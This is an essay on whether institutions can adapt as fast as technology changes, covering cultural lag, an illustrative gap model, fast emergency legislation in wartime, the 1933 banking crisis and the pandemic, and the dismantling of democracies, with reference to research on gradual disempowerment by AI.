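A state can borrow experts faster than it can train them, as Britain did in 1840 when it made army engineers its first railway inspectors. Money can attract more experts but can't greatly shorten their education. Fast change also makes existing knowledge out of date. An official who needs five years to master a technology that changes beyond recognition every two will never quite catch up, and hiring more people like her does not solve the problem.

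Cohort replacement, in which younger people take the place of older ones, is the item on the list that depends most on calendar time. If people vote for about sixty years, roughly 1.7 per cent of voters leave the electorate each year. At that rate, half the electorate turns over in thirty years, but only about 8 per cent does in five.

Attitudes can change faster than this because people change their minds. In Gallup's polls, American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 71 per cent in 2023. Turnover replaces about 45 per cent of voters in that time, so it could explain the whole 44-point rise only if nearly all the voters who left had opposed same-sex marriage and nearly all who joined supported it. The sociologist Dawn Baunach found that most of the rise up to 2010 came from people who changed their views. Skills and working habits are harder to change late in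 life, so turnover may matter more for them.

In *Social Acceleration*, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues that this kind of adjustment works only at certain speeds. In early modern Europe, a son usually did his father's work. In the industrial age, he might choose a different trade but could expect to keep it for life. Now, Rosa thinks, work and family life can change several times within one lifetime. At that pace, the technology young people grow up with may be obsolete before they hold positions of power.

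### Why laws fall behind

In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn called the delay between a new machine and the customs and laws that suit it "cultural lag." One of his main examples was workplace accidents. American factories were injuring large numbers of workers by the 1870s, but an injured worker usually had to sue the employer for compensation, and often lost. States began passing lasting compensation laws about forty years later, around 1911, and most had one by 1920.

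Legal scholars now call this the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, who helped popularise the term, attributes it to laws written around the technology of their day and to legislatures, regulators and courts that have become slower. A 1986 American law let investigators read emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. Storage was expensive then, and few people kept messages that long. By 2016 people kept years of email online, and the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 to change the rule, but the Senate did not pass the bill. Almost everybody understood the problem, so more time to learn would not have helped.

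Delay can also affect how fast the technology spreads. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how people might gradually lose influence to AI, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out that employers must follow minimum wage and safety rules and pay social security contributions for human workers, but face few such costs with AI systems. Until the law changes, this difference gives firms an extra reason to replace people.

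Acting early has its own difficulty, because nobody yet knows what harm a new technology will do. David Collingridge, a British writer on technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easy to change at that stage, but by the time the harm is plain, industries and habits have grown up around it and change is expensive. He mentioned a British royal commission of the 1900s that thought the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they raised from untarred roads. In 1930, road accidents killed more than 7,000 people in Britain, which then had only about 2.3 million motor vehicles.

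Speed makes the dilemma worse when lawmaking takes a fixed time. Suppose a technology's harms become visible after ten years and its design becomes too hard to change after thirty, so legislators have twenty years to act with good information. If the technology develops and spreads ten times as fast, they learn about the harms after one year but have only two years to act, and a law that takes five years to pass comes too late. Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct later, which helps at any speed.

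Legislatures are slow partly by design. In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that liberal thinkers expected each branch of government to focus on a different time. Legislators debate at length and make general rules for the future, judges look back at what people have done, and the executive deals with the present. When events speed up, general rules go out of date sooner and legislators hand more decisions to presidents and ministries. Rosa adds that debate takes longer as societies become more diverse, because more groups expect a say and share fewer assumptions.

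A state can therefore respond faster by letting the executive decide, but this moves power to the executive, so a response meant to limit one shift in power can cause another.

### A model of the gap

The simple model below is an illustration and comes from no published study. Its numbers are invented. Measure technological change in years' worth of change at its normal speed, so that the speed g is 1 normally and 10 after a tenfold acceleration. Let G be the gap between the technology and the institutions that deal with it. If institutions close a fraction k of the gap each year, then

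dG/dt = g − kG.

The gap stops changing when institutions close it as fast as the technology opens it, which happens at G = g/k. With k = 0.04 and normal speed, it settles at 1/0.04, or 25 years' worth of change. If technology then speeds up tenfold, the gap t years later is

G(t) = 250 − 225e^(−0.04t).

After ten years the gap is about 99. If k triples to 0.12 when technology speeds up, the gap is about 66 instead.

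| Speed of technology (g) | Fraction of the gap closed each year (k) | Gap after ten years | Where the gap settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 25 | 25 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 41 | 75 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 99 | 250 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 66 | 83 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 25 | 25 |

The model is built on a fairly generous assumption, that institutions adjust faster as they fall further behind. At ten times the speed of change and with k unchanged, they make about 26 years' worth of adjustment in ten years, compared with 10 at the original speed. The gap still almost quadruples. To hold it at 25, they would have to close it ten times as fast.

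The model leaves out a lot. Nobody has measured k, and it would differ between a court, a school system and an electorate. Institutions often change in bursts, so k might be close to zero for years and then jump. It might also fall if the people who gain from a technology use their new power to block reform. The model assumes that institutions respond only to change that has already happened, although governments sometimes act in advance. It also doesn't measure the harm a gap does, and a 25-year gap in the rules for household appliances might hardly matter.

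Politics can also slow the technology, which would lower g. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. They put the value of projects cancelled over three years at $85 billion. Jedlička similarly objects that forecasts of gradual decline include feedback that makes matters worse but none that holds the technology back.

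### Did people need time, or did rulers need people?

The model also assumes that institutions have a reason to close the gap. Kulveit and colleagues argue that they had one because states and businesses depended on people. States needed workers to run the economy, taxpayers to fund the government and soldiers to fight. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, Kulveit and colleagues attribute much of the growth of more responsive government to this dependence. Voting is the visible way to influence a government, but they think the dependence behind it may matter more. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order.

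On this account, people could adjust to earlier technologies because they could still withhold their labor. Machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, but employers still needed workers for others. An AI that could do nearly all kinds of work would take away that power. Governments could tax the owners of AI systems instead of wage earners, and could use machines to watch and control the public. None of this requires sudden progress. Kulveit and colleagues describe what could happen without any jump in AI's abilities, and Drago and Laine expect slower progress than the most aggressive forecasts. If these writers are right, even slow AI progress could prevent political adjustment.

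*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an unlikely but serious outcome in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions.

Drago and Laine compare AI with oil. Governments that depend on oil or minerals often neglect their citizens, because a better-educated population would add little to their income. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If AI profits pushed the company-tax share towards those levels, Drago and Laine would see it as a sign that governments were coming to need their citizens less.

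Their most detailed example, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is harder for them to explain. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had had the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell from 263 to 109 over the same years. Both countries had the same amount of time and neither ruler depended much on his people's work, so neither factor can explain the difference.

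Eibl and Hertog think credible threats of revolt persuaded some oil-rich rulers, including Oman's, to spend on their people. This is close to Acemoglu and Robinson's account of why Britain widened the vote. Drago and Laine don't think such threats would work on a government with advanced AI, which could spot nearly all its opponents early and might have cheap autonomous drones to use against them. A ruler who gave way could also return to repression later.

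Being needed has not always protected people. Eastern European lords needed their peasants after the plague, and slave owners needed slaves. British cotton mills relied on women for more than a century before any woman could vote for Parliament. Workers benefited from being needed when they could leave, strike or refuse, so freedom to organise also mattered. Still, the handloom weavers' history fits an explanation based on employers' need for workers better than one based on time. The weavers had a century to win a minimum wage, but for most of it employers had little use for them.

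*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes replying to Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people would keep economic power even without wages, because they would own the companies and machines and governments could impose a tax of more than 50 per cent on any income that AI systems earned. It also argues that if the danger grows gradually, people will come to understand it far better than they do now and will have capable AI to help them respond.

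This is a good reply to the prediction that everybody loses power, but it offers ordinary people much less reassurance. The notes accept that states may lose their reason to serve citizens whose work has no value, and that power may pass to a few owners, executives and officials. A high tax on AI protects everyone else only if they can still make the government collect it and share out the revenue.

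Norway's experience suggests they might. When it discovered oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with capable officials and little corruption. Its oil fund now holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Drago and Laine also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti (2019), which found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. But Norway still needs its workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so it can't show how a democracy would treat people it did not need at all.

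If rights can outlast the dependence that produced them, time matters even under the rival explanation. People who lose their bargaining power gradually can use what remains to secure their position in law, which they could not do if they lost it suddenly. Jedlička thinks they would probably try. He complains that Kulveit and colleagues barely consider open conflict because they assume AI-equipped security forces would suppress a revolt. That assumption holds only once the forces have such systems, so people would have to organise before then.

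Workers may have less time to adjust than the pace of AI development implies. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills they think AI will take over. Workers would then become easier to replace, and lose some of their bargaining power, before any machine could do their jobs.

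## How fast can institutions act in war or pandemic?

Workers who are about to lose their bargaining power need new laws quickly. In emergencies, states have sometimes passed laws within a day, which is the best evidence against the premise that politics cannot speed up to match technology. But governments had usually prepared for years beforehand, and acting so fast often had drawbacks.

### Britain in May 1940

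German tanks reached the Channel coast on 20 May 1940. Two days later Clement Attlee, the Labour leader and a minister in Winston Churchill's new coalition, asked the House of Commons to take a bill through all its stages that afternoon. The bill let the government take control of any property and order any person to do any work. Attlee said that the Minister of Labour would set pay and hours and that a tax would take all excess profits (roughly, those above pre-war levels), according to Hansard (1940), the official record of debates. The Commons finished in under two hours and the Lords in a few moments, according to Hansard (1940) for the Australian parliament, which debated a similar bill a month later. The king approved the British bill the same day.

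Parliament could move this fast because it had already done much of the work. The bill extended the Emergency Powers (Defence) Act of 1939, which MPs had passed under the same one-day procedure the previous August. That act let ministers seize property and bypass many existing laws, according to UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939*. Australia's government also had draft war laws ready in Canberra, adapted from British ones, according to the Australian Hansard (1939).

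MPs had little opportunity to object that afternoon. James Maxton, a socialist MP, noticed that Attlee was precise about seizing labour but vague about property. He did not force a vote because he expected his side to look "ludicrously small". Willie Gallacher, a Communist, called the bill an attempt by the ruling class to conquer the working class.

The British government took much longer to use its emergency powers than Parliament took to grant them. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, preferred persuasion and did not bar workers in essential industries from leaving their jobs until March 1941. Some historians regard the act as largely a symbolic gesture to intimidate the enemy, according to UK Parliament's account, *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940*.

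### American factories and taxes

Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on 7 December 1941. American car makers built more than three million cars that year and stopped making them for civilians in February 1942. The United States built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944.

This conversion had also begun earlier, as Britain, France and the American government had been ordering weapons since 1940. Ford started building its bomber plant at Willow Run, near Detroit, in the spring of 1941. The plant completed its first bombers in the autumn of 1942 and reached its target of one an hour only in 1944. Even with unlimited orders and urgent government demand, the new factory took about three years to reach full speed.

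Congress changed the income tax almost as quickly. Fewer than 4 million Americans owed the tax in 1939, and more than 42 million did in 1945. The Revenue Act of October 1942 lowered the income at which people started paying. From July 1943 employers deducted the tax from wages, because millions of new taxpayers could not easily save up for a yearly bill. Employers had been deducting Social Security contributions since 1937, so they knew how to do this.

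### The vote in 1918

In Britain, the First World War expanded the franchise as well as state powers. The Representation of the People Act of February 1918 gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to women over 30 who met a small property qualification. The electorate grew from under 8 million to over 21 million.

The First World War forced Parliament to deal with voting rights. Men usually had to live in one place for a year before they could vote, so soldiers and munitions workers who had moved were losing their votes. A conference of MPs and peers met from October 1916 and recommended reforms in January 1917. But women had been petitioning for the vote since 1866, and in 1911 the Commons had supported a women's suffrage bill in principle by 255 votes to 88. The war may have removed an obstacle more than it changed minds. Parliament also left many of the young women who had worked in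 munitions factories without the vote until 1928.

France fought the same war and had similar labour shortages. Its lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate blocked it, and French women first voted in 1945. So a war could create an opening for reform without determining who would benefit.

### The American bank panic of 1933

On 1 March 1933 the head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York warned Washington that the bank's gold had fallen below the legal minimum. People were exchanging paper dollars for gold, and banks were failing across the country. Franklin Roosevelt became president on 4 March and closed every bank thirty-six hours later. On 9 March Congress received the Emergency Banking Act, passed it and sent it to Roosevelt to sign that evening. Greene's *Emergency Banking Act of 1933* notes that many members had no chance to read it.

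The new government had written little of this itself. Treasury staff had prepared the act under the previous president, Herbert Hoover. Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933* recounts that Roosevelt's order closing the banks also came from drafts written for Hoover.

Officials divided the banks into sound ones, weak ones that might recover and insolvent ones that would stay shut. The first banks reopened on 13 March, and by 15 March banks with 90 per cent of the country's banking resources were open again. By the end of the month the public had returned about two-thirds of the cash it had withdrawn during the panic. About 4,000 banks never reopened. Silber argues in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that the act worked because it encouraged the Federal Reserve to guarantee, in effect, every deposit in the reopened banks.

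The banking law took one day to pass, but the government acted only about three years after banks began failing in large numbers. In early March Hoover refused to meet his Treasury secretary about closing the banks, and New York's leading bankers opposed a closure in their state because it would hurt their prestige. They said they "would rather stay open and take their beating".

### The pandemic of 2020

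The World Health Organization described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Sixteen days later the United States enacted the CARES Act, a $2.2 trillion package of payments, loans and unemployment benefits. The Senate had passed it 96 to 0. By early June the tax authority had made about 160 million payments to households, many of them to bank accounts it already had on file.

Congress would have liked to replace unemployed people's lost wages, but many state offices had computers too outdated to calculate individual amounts. It therefore added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, and many low-paid workers received more than they had earned at work. The speed of the response also made fraud easier. The inspector general of the Small Business Administration later estimated that possible fraudsters had received more than $200 billion from the two main emergency loan programmes.

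Covid-19 vaccines came faster than most experts expected. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December. The previous record, for mumps, was about four years, so the developers worked four to five times as fast, which is less than the 7.5 times needed in the earlier invented example.

Scientists had studied messenger RNA, the material in the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines, for decades. By 2017 they had also worked out how to stabilise the spike protein of a related coronavirus, so they knew which part of the new virus to target. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Pfizer's trial needed 170 cases among some 43,000 volunteers, and these accumulated sooner because the disease was spreading fast. But the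 volunteers still needed two doses three weeks apart, and American regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second.

The European Union took longer. In July 2020 its leaders agreed to borrow €750 billion together, which northern governments had refused to do during the euro debt crisis of 2010–12. All 27 member states then had to approve the borrowing, and the EU sold the first bonds in June 2021.

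Parliaments also had to change how they worked. The European Parliament held its first remote vote on 26 March 2020, and British MPs began voting remotely on 12 May. Britain's government let remote voting lapse about three weeks later, although the pandemic had not ended.

### What made the speed possible

| Response | Trigger | Decision | Time taken | What already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
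| British control of labour and property | German attack in the west, 10 May 1940 | 22 May 1940 | 12 days | The 1939 act and draft regulations |
| End of American civilian car production | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | February 1942 | 9 weeks | Factories and two years of arms orders |
| Mass income tax in the US | Pearl Harbor, December 1941 | October 1942 | 10 months | An income tax and payroll deductions |
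| Wider British franchise | Outbreak of war, August 1914 | February 1918 | 42 months | A suffrage campaign since 1866 |
| American bank rescue | Gold shortage, 1 March 1933 | 9 March 1933 | 8 days | Drafts written for Hoover |
| CARES Act | WHO statement, 11 March 2020 | 27 March 2020 | 16 days | Tax records and benefit offices |
| COVID-19 vaccine | Genetic sequence, January 2020 | 2 December 2020 | Under 11 months | Decades of research |
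| EU joint borrowing | WHO statement, 11 March 2020 | 21 July 2020 | 4 months | An EU budget and small earlier loans |

Most of the fast responses shared four conditions. The threat was visible in soldiers, queues outside banks or crowded hospitals. Politicians mostly agreed on the goal, even when they disagreed about the means. Governments and firms already had the plans, offices, factories or scientific work they needed. And legislatures left the details to the executive. Attlee told MPs that his bill merely enabled ministers to make regulations, and MPs had to wait to see what those would be.

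Widening the franchise was the slowest response in the table and the only one that gave lasting legal power to people who had lacked it. The other responses protected people, paid them or directed them. Emergencies mostly speed up what an executive can do for people or to them, so if the worry about AI is that people will lose power, the speed of emergency responses is weaker evidence than it first appears.

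### Powers that outlast the emergency

The American economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that emergencies have a ratchet effect on government, which grows in a crisis and shrinks afterwards, but not to the size it would otherwise have had. The crisis leaves behind laws, agencies, court precedents and a public more used to government control, all of which make the next expansion easier.

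After the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson asked Congress to repeal his wartime powers. According to the U.S. Senate's *Summary of Emergency Power Statutes* (1973), Congress kept only two laws, one on food and the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. President Franklin Roosevelt used the 1917 act to close the banks in 1933, in peacetime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Emergency Powers*, the Emergency Banking Act then extended it to any national emergency that a president declared.

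The 1933 emergency was still legally in force forty years after the banks reopened. In 1973 a Senate committee found four such emergencies, which activated 470 provisions of federal law. These provisions let a president seize property, restrict travel or impose martial law, and no part of the government had kept a complete list of them. Congress ended the four emergencies with the National Emergencies Act of 1976, as the journalist Becky Little recounts.

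The National Emergencies Act of 1976 required presidents to renew each emergency every year, but renewal became routine. The Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the emergency that President Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 as still in force in 2026, along with the one that followed the attacks of September 2001. Emergencies affect most Americans less than their number suggests. The Federation of American Scientists (2021) counted 38 in force and noted that they typically froze the property of particular people or restricted their finances.

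Other wartime changes did not last. American federal spending rose from just under 10 per cent of national income in 1940 to about 43 per cent in 1944, but fell below 12 per cent by 1948. Car makers resumed making cars in 1945. But the mass income tax stayed, perhaps because deductions from wages made it easy to collect and the government soon had new uses for the money. Higgs's critics can reply that governments grew in most rich countries during the twentieth century, so some of the growth would have happened without a crisis.

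Changes that are hard to reverse can also protect people. British women kept the vote they won in 1918 and gained it on equal terms with men ten years later. The economists Bjornskov and Voigt find that voting rights and emergency powers have sometimes expanded together, because elites who agreed to widen the vote often received emergency powers in return. They also find that countries very rarely remove emergency provisions from their constitutions.

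### Hungary's rule by decree

Hungary declared a "state of danger", a form of emergency, on 11 March 2020. Its constitution let the government issue emergency decrees, but each lapsed after 15 days unless parliament extended it. On 30 March, the Hungarian National Assembly's *Act XII of 2020 on the containment of coronavirus* let the government override any law and keep its decrees in force until the emergency ended, and only the government could end the emergency. But the act also required ministers to report regularly to parliament and provided for the Constitutional Court to keep working.

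Hungary's government ended the emergency on 18 June 2020, after more than 150 decrees. But the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2022), a human rights group, found that a law passed that week made the power to override any law permanent, in almost the same words. The power would now apply automatically in any future state of danger, and the government declared one that November. In February 2021 it ended that emergency and declared another starting the same day, which kept 70 decrees in force. The Constitutional Court declined to rule on three disputed decrees because they had expired before it reached them.

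Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, declared a further emergency over the war in Ukraine in May 2022. That emergency, and with it rule by decree, ended on 14 May 2026, a month after he lost an election, according to Dayanc (2026), in *Hungary ends state of emergency imposed during pandemic, Ukraine war*. But parliament turned the emergency decrees into ordinary law, according to *„Ne întoarcem la normalitate.” Noul guvern ungar anunţă încheierea stării de urgenţă* (2026), by the Romanian broadcaster Digi24. The new government also extended a separate emergency over migration, in place since 2016, to the end of 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026).

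Hungary's democracy had been weakening since 2010, so the emergency powers can't explain the whole decline. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) covers 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 59 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A later version, *Autocratization by Decree*, gives 75 per cent. Both figures are relative. If, for illustration, 4 in 100 democracies eroded in a normal year, a 75 per cent increase would mean 7 in 100 under an emergency.

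The estimates do not show that emergencies cause all the extra risk. Leaders who already want more power may be more likely to declare an emergency, and so may governments that are already in trouble. In the first half of 2020, about half the world's states declared an emergency over the same virus, and newer and weaker democracies were more likely to do so than mature ones. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and also make it worse. One of their examples is Turkey, where President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used the emergency declared after a failed coup in 2016 to dismiss more than 100,000 public employees.

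### When the conditions do not hold

In August 1941, with the war in Europe almost two years old, the US House of Representatives voted by 203 to 202 to extend conscripts' army service. On 8 December, the day after Pearl Harbor, it voted for war by 388 to 1. Germany and Japan had been dangerous all along, but Americans had disagreed about how much their own country was at risk.

Firms were also reluctant to switch to war production while the threat was disputed. In December 1940 the union leader Walter Reuther proposed using spare capacity in car factories to build 500 aircraft a day. The car makers, whose sales were booming, rejected the plan. The government could not easily overrule them because it needed their factories and engineers, and most of the industry converted only after Pearl Harbor.

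Governments facing a gradual threat have no obvious day on which to act, and declaring an emergency can be a poor way to respond. In 2021 Elizabeth Goitein, a specialist in emergency powers at the Brennan Center, argued against declaring one over climate change, though she accepted that the threat was serious. American emergency powers mostly let presidents act against particular people and property, but a slow change in the whole economy calls for laws and budgets that last for decades.

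States find it even harder to act against a danger that comes from their allies or from firms they depend on. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, Congress took 18 days to authorise $700 billion to rescue the financial system. It took another 21 months to pass the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened the rules on banks, and regulators were still finishing some of those rules in late 2013. Everybody could see the crisis and Congress had the same powers throughout, but the banks wanted the rescue and lobbied against many of the rules.

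A shift of power caused by AI could easily fail on all these counts. It might build up through thousands of separate business decisions, experts might disagree about whether it was happening, and the companies gaining power might be the government's own suppliers. An accident or attack could make the danger visible overnight, and a legislature might then act within days if somebody had a draft law ready. It would probably give ministers more power, which would help against a company but make matters worse if the ministers themselves were using AI to escape control.

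## How quickly can a democracy be dismantled?

Leaders can dismantle a democracy in a single night, or by small legal steps over a decade. Soldiers ended Chile's democracy in one day in 1973, whereas Viktor Orbán took about eight years to turn Hungary from a liberal democracy into what many researchers call an autocracy. People find both kinds of takeover hard to resist, but for different reasons.

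### Coups

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup as an illegal and open attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to remove the sitting leader. A coup succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts, or seven to eight a year, of which 227 succeeded. A later count in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* reaches 491, so the rate has since fallen to two or three a year. About half still succeed.

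That success rate probably overstates the chance that any given group of officers would have, because failed plotters risk prison or death and so usually act only when they expect to win. The 491 attempts are spread over more than 12,000 country-years, or about one attempt per country every 25 years. Most coups remove dictators, so the figures are better evidence of how fast governments in general fall than of how fast democracies do.

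In 1973 Chile was a democracy that had held regular elections for four decades. A tank regiment tried to overthrow President Salvador Allende that June but failed within hours, because the army's commander, Carlos Prats, stayed loyal. Prats resigned in August after other generals turned against him, and Allende replaced him with Augusto Pinochet. On the morning of 11 September the navy seized the port of Valparaíso, and plotters pushed aside the loyal heads of the navy and the police. Aircraft bombed the transmitters of pro-government radio stations, then the presidential palace. Allende was dead by mid-afternoon. The new junta dissolved Congress within two weeks and banned the left-wing parties within about a month. Chileans did not elect another president until 1989.

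The takeover itself took a day, but it became possible only after the officers who would have refused had gone.

### Germany in 1933

Adolf Hitler became chancellor legally, in a cabinet with only two other Nazis. He then removed nearly every check on his government in 165 days.

| Date in 1933 | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 0 | President Paul von Hindenburg appoints Hitler |
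| 4 February | 5 | A decree lets the government ban meetings and newspapers |
| 28 February | 29 | The day after a fire at the parliament building, Hindenburg suspends civil liberties by decree |
| 5 March | 34 | The Nazis win 43.9 per cent of the vote, and a majority with their nationalist allies |
| 23 March | 52 | Parliament passes the Enabling Act by 444 to 94, letting the cabinet make laws alone |
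| 7 April | 67 | A new law lets the government dismiss Jewish and politically opposed officials |
| 2 May | 92 | Nazi paramilitaries occupy the trade unions' offices |
| 22 June | 143 | The government bans the Social Democrats |
| 14 July | 165 | The Nazis become the only legal party |

The Enabling Act needed a two-thirds majority. Police had arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and the Catholic Centre Party voted for it, partly because Hitler had promised to respect the Church's rights.

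German democracy had been weakening for years before Hitler took power. From 1930 chancellors governed mostly by presidential decree, because they had no majority in parliament. In July 1932 the national government removed the elected government of Prussia, which covered about three-fifths of the country. The state had therefore already lost much of its protection against dictatorship when Hitler took over, so dismantling democracy took longer than 165 days.

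Germans had defeated a faster takeover thirteen years earlier. In March 1920 a paramilitary brigade occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army would not fire on the rebels, but the legal government and the unions called a general strike, many officials refused Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused him money. He gave up after four days. In 1933 about six million Germans were unemployed, so a strike would have been much weaker. The Social Democrats and Communists were also bitter enemies, and Hitler, unlike Kapp, had been appointed to office. The union leaders tried to save their organisations by joining the government's May Day celebrations, but the Nazis seized the unions the next morning.

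### Erosion by elected leaders

*On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), by the political scientist Nancy Bermeo, describes six ways democracies are undermined. She finds that three openly illegal methods have become less common since the Cold War: classic coups, sudden suspensions of the constitution by elected leaders, and blatant fraud on election day. More coup leaders now promise early elections, and more governments tilt elections long before polling day, for example by restricting the opposition's access to television. The sixth method is executive aggrandizement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power step by step, usually through parliament, the courts or a referendum.

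In *A third wave of autocratization is here* (2019), Anna Lührmann and Staffan Lindberg attribute about 70 per cent of the democratic reversals since the mid-1990s to gradual erosion. In earlier periods, foreign invasions, military coups and leaders who abolished institutions outright played a much larger part.

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the annual report of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, based on ratings by thousands of experts. It finds 44 countries becoming more autocratic. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 are now autocracies. That proportion probably overstates the danger, because countries leave the list when they recover. Brazil and Poland, for example, both reversed their decline before democracy broke down.

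Democratic decline has typically taken about a decade. Nord and colleagues think the United States has moved much faster. On their democracy scale from 0 to 1, its score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop that took Orbán more than four years in Hungary and the leaders of India and Turkey about ten. The score for Congress's checks on the president fell most, by nearly a third in 2025, but freedom of expression, civil rights and the rule of law also declined sharply. Nord and colleagues count only six larger one-year falls in any country since 2000. Five followed military coups, and the sixth was in Tunisia, where the president seized extra powers.

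These scores depend on the judgement of experts, who may be reacting to alarming news. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked instead at more objective signs, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little evidence of a worldwide decline. The American figure also doesn't yet include the 2026 congressional elections, because V-Dem rates the quality of elections only in election years.

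### Hungary, year by year

Orbán had already been prime minister from 1998 to 2002. His party, Fidesz, returned in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, which was enough to change the constitution without any other party's support.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Parliament creates a media regulator staffed by Fidesz nominees and limits the Constitutional Court's power over budget laws |
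| 2011 | Fidesz passes a new constitution alone, enlarges the Constitutional Court and rewrites the election law in its own favour |
| 2012 | A lower retirement age forces out some 270 judges, and the EU's top court later rules it illegal |
| 2013 | Parliament writes into the constitution several measures that the Constitutional Court had struck down |
| 2014 | Fidesz wins two-thirds of the seats with 45 per cent of the vote |
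| 2016 | The leading opposition newspaper closes |
| 2017 | A new law threatens the Central European University, which then moves most of its teaching to Vienna |
| 2018 | Friendly owners give more than 400 media outlets to one pro-government foundation |
| 2021 | The government transfers most state universities to foundations run largely by its allies |
| 2023 | Parliament creates an office to investigate threats to national "sovereignty" |

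Nord and colleagues have classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018, meaning that it held multiparty elections that were not free and fair enough to count as democratic. But Fidesz had rewritten the constitution and the election law and changed the membership of the highest court within its first two years in power. Much of what came later protected or extended those changes. Hungarians who waited until the overall result was clear missed the period when opposition might have mattered most.

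Orbán nevertheless lost the election of 12 April 2026, in which Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats, according to Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*. Four years earlier Orbán's party, Fidesz, had won about 68 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote. The election law, which exaggerates the winner's lead, had helped Orbán while he was ahead, and it then gave Magyar enough seats to change the constitution. Turnout rose from about 70 to 79 per cent.

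Magyar has used that power quickly. In June parliament voted 135 to 50 to limit prime ministers to eight years in office, according to Gândul's *Parlamentul maghiar a adoptat un amendament constituțional*. The limit counts past terms, so it excludes Orbán, who has served for twenty years. A further set of twelve changes would remove four of the fifteen constitutional judges by restoring a retirement age of 70, and would stop several leading Fidesz politicians from standing again. According to Lidovky.cz's *Fidesz přepnul prezidenta na ruční ovládání, tvrdí premiér Magyar*, Human Rights Watch compared the changes with those of the Fidesz era. András Baka, the chief judge whose term Fidesz cut short in 2011, said the changes were justified if they lead to a new constitutional order.

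Magyar could become the next leader to govern without effective checks. But Tisza plans to make two-thirds majorities harder to win, according to Teraz.sk's *Maďarská Tisza chce sťažiť získanie ústavnej väčšiny v parlamente* (2026). That would remove the main tool that both governments have used.

Hungarians took sixteen years to replace Orbán. Chileans waited about as long for an elected president, and West Germans for a democratic constitution. Democracy did not return any sooner where it had fallen quickly, though three cases are too few to establish a rule.

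### Why people resist too late

In a coup, opponents have no time to organise and little idea what others are doing. Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore seize radio and television stations early and announce that they have already succeeded. People who might have resisted stay at home because they think everyone else has accepted the result.

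During gradual erosion, people have plenty of time to resist, but no single step seems worth a fight. Suppose that protesting would cost a citizen £100 in lost wages and risk, and that each of ten new laws harms her by £30. Protesting against any one law would cost her more than the law would harm her, although the ten laws together harm her by £300. Protest also becomes more expensive as the laws accumulate, because the government gains control of more jobs, newspapers and courts.

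Erosion is also hard to recognise because many of its steps look normal. Other democracies have constitutional courts appointed by parliament or election laws that favour large parties. Kim Lane Scheppele, an American scholar of Hungarian law, called Orbán's system a "Frankenstate" because he had assembled it from rules that each existed in some respectable country. Anyone who objected to one rule had to explain why it was acceptable elsewhere.

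Hitler combined legal methods with speed. He used laws, decrees and votes, so his opponents could not agree on when he had broken the constitution, and he moved so fast that they had only weeks to decide.

### Six hours in Seoul

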